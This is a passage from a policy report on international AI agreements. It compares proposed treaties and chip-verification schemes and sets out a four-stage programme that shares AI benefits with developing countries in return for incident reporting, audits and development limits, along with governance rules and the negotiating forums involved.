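| Chips for Peace | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | As members | Domestic safety rules and export controls | Inspections, peer review and intelligence |
| International AI agency and chip agreement | Help with skills and research, and the right to import advanced chips | Help grows with the agency; the chip condition comes last | Regulation that meets the agency's standards | Remote monitoring, then audits and inspections |
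| Certification of countries | Trade in AI products with other certified countries | After certification | National rules that meet a common standard | Review of each country's regulation |
| Conditional safety treaty | Benefit sharing and trade, with details left open | Left open | Audits, and pauses when risks are too high | Safety institutes, reports from cloud companies, and inspections |
| US-China-led halt | Continued use of current AI, and access to monitored infrastructure | As members | No training above the limit, and restrictions on research | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and intelligence |

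Scher and colleagues propose the strictest of these plans, but they also outline a gradual route to their agreement, in which countries pool resources and share some benefits of AI before any country accepts binding limits.

A first programme should be able to continue under any of these agreements, including a halt. Most of the projects in this report could. Adapting an open model to Amharic, for example, would take far less compute than the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. The shared pool of 1,000 chips would be a problem, however, because it would have to move to a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run on the whole pool would also reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in 29 days, so a 90-day run would be illegal. Before universities design projects around the pool, donors should warn them of these restrictions.

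The benefits may also have to flow towards the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses game theory to ask whether a state that is ahead in AI would join a treaty at all. In a simplified version, cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A state has an 80% chance of winning, but racing brings a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is then worth

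0.8 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.96,

so the leader does slightly better by joining. If the risk of catastrophe is only 10%, racing is worth 1.08, and the state that is behind would have to offer a concession worth more than 0.08. Clinics and cloud credits have no part in that bargain, which is another reason not to delay them for it.

### A four-stage example

Suppose the donors from the previous section want to offer their five countries a route from basic help to full membership of an agreement.

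| Stage | What the country receives | What it does in return | What could move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basics | Connections, training, local-language data and narrow tools | Keeps accounts secure and allows financial audits | Nothing related to the talks |
| 2. Wider access | A stronger hosted model with higher usage limits | Reports serious AI incidents within 72 hours | Concealing an incident |
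| 3. Compute | Time on a shared pool of 1,000 chips | Meets security standards, checks who the users are, and accepts two audits a year | Reselling time, running an unapproved project or refusing an audit |
| 4. Full membership | Reserved capacity, early access to the best models, and a share of the income from them | Accepts limits on AI development that others can verify | Breaking a limit or obstructing verification |

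Stage one has no safety conditions because its benefits are low-risk and the other stages depend on them. A donor can stop paying for a project that fails or loses money to fraud, but should not cut off a village's connection because its government has left the talks.

Stage two needs a precise definition of an incident. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, while *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* uses a different source that recorded more than 7,900 in 2024. A health ministry asked only to report "incidents" could not tell which events to include. The donors might begin with events that killed or seriously injured someone, shut down an essential service, or involved an AI agent getting into a system without permission.

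The rules must also reward honest reporting. If countries lost access whenever something went wrong, they would hide their failures. The number of incidents a country reports should therefore never count against it, but concealing an incident should. Donors and AI companies should report under the same rules, since recipients need to know about failures in the models they use.

In stage three, the strength of the audits may matter more than the size of the penalty. At $2 an hour for each chip, a year's use of the whole pool is worth about $17.5 million. Suppose a company that cannot legally buy the time offers twice the market price. An official who accepts can gain an extra $17.5 million for the ministry. If the penalty is losing the pool for two years, at a cost of $35 million, cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. Two audits a year may not catch cheating that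 often, so the provider should also check continuously who is logging in and what they are running.

The chips should stay in a data centre that the recipient does not control, at least until stage four. If a government leaves the programme, the provider can close its accounts and the other countries can keep using the pool. Researchers have proposed hardware that would stop working unless several parties kept renewing its licence. This could one day make it safer to put the chips in the recipient's own country, but a programme that starts in 2027 shouldn't depend on it.

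Stage four can begin only when a comprehensive agreement is in force and inspectors can check its limits. The frontier AI states have to accept limits too, or countries with little AI will be giving up ambitions that the leaders keep. Most of the five countries would have little to give up, but one with its own frontier programme could reasonably ask for a larger share of the benefits.

### Who decides when a country moves

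Three groups should share these decisions. Independent auditors establish the facts. A board of donors and recipients decides whether a country changes stage, with a majority needed on each side, as in the ozone fund. The provider can suspend a dangerous account immediately but cannot change a country's stage.

A country moves up after it meets the published conditions at two consecutive reviews, six months apart. The board should reserve the money in advance and should not be able to refuse a country that has met them. Without that guarantee, donors could keep adding requirements, and a ministry would have little reason to spend money on a secure data centre.

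After a breach, a country gets 90 days to fix the problem, unless the breach creates immediate danger. If the country fails to fix it, it drops one stage and can return after two clean reviews. Under Belfield's chip agreement, members can similarly reconsider a country that comes back into compliance. Buying from a rival supplier or voting against a donor at the United Nations would not count as a breach.

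The rules should bind donors as well. If a donor falls more than six months behind on delivering a benefit, the duties the recipient accepted in return for it should pause, except for security rules on any compute the recipient still uses. The board should publish late deliveries alongside breaches, so that other countries can see which side failed.

### Why recipients may doubt later benefits

Even with these rules, a recipient may doubt that stage four will ever begin. A new government may dislike the programme, or a parliament may refuse to fund it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and then gave notice that it would leave again, so officials elsewhere have good reason to ask how long an American promise will last.

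Delay makes promises less valuable. Suppose a ministry sees a 10% chance each year that the giver will abandon its promise for good. A single payment of $100 million at the end of ten years is then worth about $35 million to the ministry today, even before allowing for inflation. Ten yearly payments of $10 million are worth about $59 million. Providing stage-four benefits year by year, as inspectors confirm that members are keeping the limits, would therefore be better than promising a large reward at the end.

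The hardest case is when AI makes the giver much more powerful than everyone else. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. A promise to keep sharing benefits raises much the same problem. The giver's leaders may be replaced, or may want different things once they have more power. A penalty that looks severe now may also be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

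Generous gifts do not solve this. Patell and Guest argue that a state expecting to dominate its rivals would willingly make generous gestures to keep them calm until it was strong enough to do so, and therefore the gestures would not show that it could be trusted. Public promises help somewhat more, because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a dominant state might care little about its reputation.

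Escrow is more promising because the giver loses something only if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of American AI chips in another country, where American companies could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke a commitment. The parties wouldn't have to decide when to return the deposit, but they would still have to decide how large a deposit is enough. An American government willing to attack its rivals might also take the chips back by force. For now, the US government is also very unlikely to accept the idea.

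So a state with a decisive lead could override every safeguard in this section. If it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it could ignore the board, reclaim the deposit and cut off the models, and a court ruling or a vote by recipients would not stop it. It is far from clear that any state will gain such a lead, and Patell and Guest stress that rivals don't need complete certainty to be reassured. Recipients still have reason to prefer benefits they can keep, such as trained people, power lines and models that run locally, over larger promised benefits that depend on the leader's restraint.

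### Where governments could negotiate

As of late 2026, no single forum can settle both benefit sharing and limits on AI. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in 2025, together with an independent scientific panel, and restricted it to non-military AI. Its conclusions do not bind governments, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI. But countries with no AI companies can speak there, which makes it a good place to agree on what counts as an AI incident and which basic benefits should come without conditions.

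Only the United States and China can agree to limit most frontier development. They agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

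These are real steps. Scher and colleagues place secure channels between officials in the second stage of the route they describe, well before any limits on training. But neither government has announced a threshold or a method of inspection, and two leaders can agree on guardrails in general while disagreeing about every specific one. Recipient countries are also not part of these talks.

The network of national AI safety institutes could be the most useful forum for stage three. Its members already test models together. Scholefield and colleagues report that Marta Ziosi and colleagues have recommended regional institutes for countries that lack the expertise or money to audit models themselves. An institute shared by several African countries could train auditors for the compute pool and later help check compliance with an agreement. China is not a member of the network, so American and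 Chinese experts would need another way to accept each other's results.

The work can start in all three places at once. Countries could agree on incident reports at the UN while the institutes test audit methods and the two frontier AI states discuss limits. The programme's board should send observers or reports to each, because otherwise negotiators may design rules that the existing projects can't follow.

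### Should recipients help write the terms?

O'Keefe thinks that countries likely to receive benefits should lead in defining them and help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. One practical reason is that needs differ. A country with good universities may want compute, while a neighbour that needs electricity would gain nothing from it. Recipients can also choose other suppliers. If an American-led programme attaches conditions that recipients had no part in writing, China's offers of training and technology with fewer conditions will look better.

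Participation also makes a promise more believable. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that controls the agreement. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore those suggestions and adopt its own amendments without the other parties' consent. A recipient would accept limits in return for access, but two other governments could rewrite the terms of that access.

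The case for such a small council is speed. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer decision-makers can respond faster when the technology changes, and a dangerous new training method might require a response before 150 governments could vote. The plant treaty partly supports this worry, since its members spent 12 years trying to revise its payment rules and failed again in 2025. In large meetings, one determined government can also block something that nearly all the others want.

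Dividing the decisions would meet much of this objection. Recipients should have an equal vote on what the programme shares, how it divides the money and what counts as a breach, since these questions are rarely urgent. A smaller group could make urgent changes to limits on frontier training, as long as every member could review them afterwards and the group could not cut anyone's benefits in the same decision. This would still leave the frontier AI states with most of the power over safety, which some developing countries will reject. But it would give recipients control over the part of the agreement that most directly affects them.

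Including more countries can still be slow, so the donors should not delay the first clinics until the agreement is final. The clinics could begin under one-year terms that the five recipient governments helped to draft, and other countries could propose changes before each renewal.

### Signs that talks have stalled

Officials seldom announce that negotiations have failed, since each side wants to avoid the blame. The board should therefore agree in advance on signs that it can observe:

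- Negotiators miss two deadlines in a row without publishing a new text.
- Governments send officials who have no authority to commit them to anything.
- Nobody has funded or scheduled a trial of verification, even on a single data centre.
- A serious incident occurs and the two frontier AI states do not use their reporting channel.
- Leaders describe the sharing programme as their main achievement when journalists ask about limits.

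One of these signs alone may mean little, because talks often slow around elections and negotiators can miss a deadline just before a deal. If three persist for 18 months, the board should treat the talks as stalled and review the held-back list. It can release anything that would have been low-risk from the start, such as extra cloud credits for universities. Large training clusters and the weights of the strongest models should stay on the list, since a failed negotiation does not make them safer to share.
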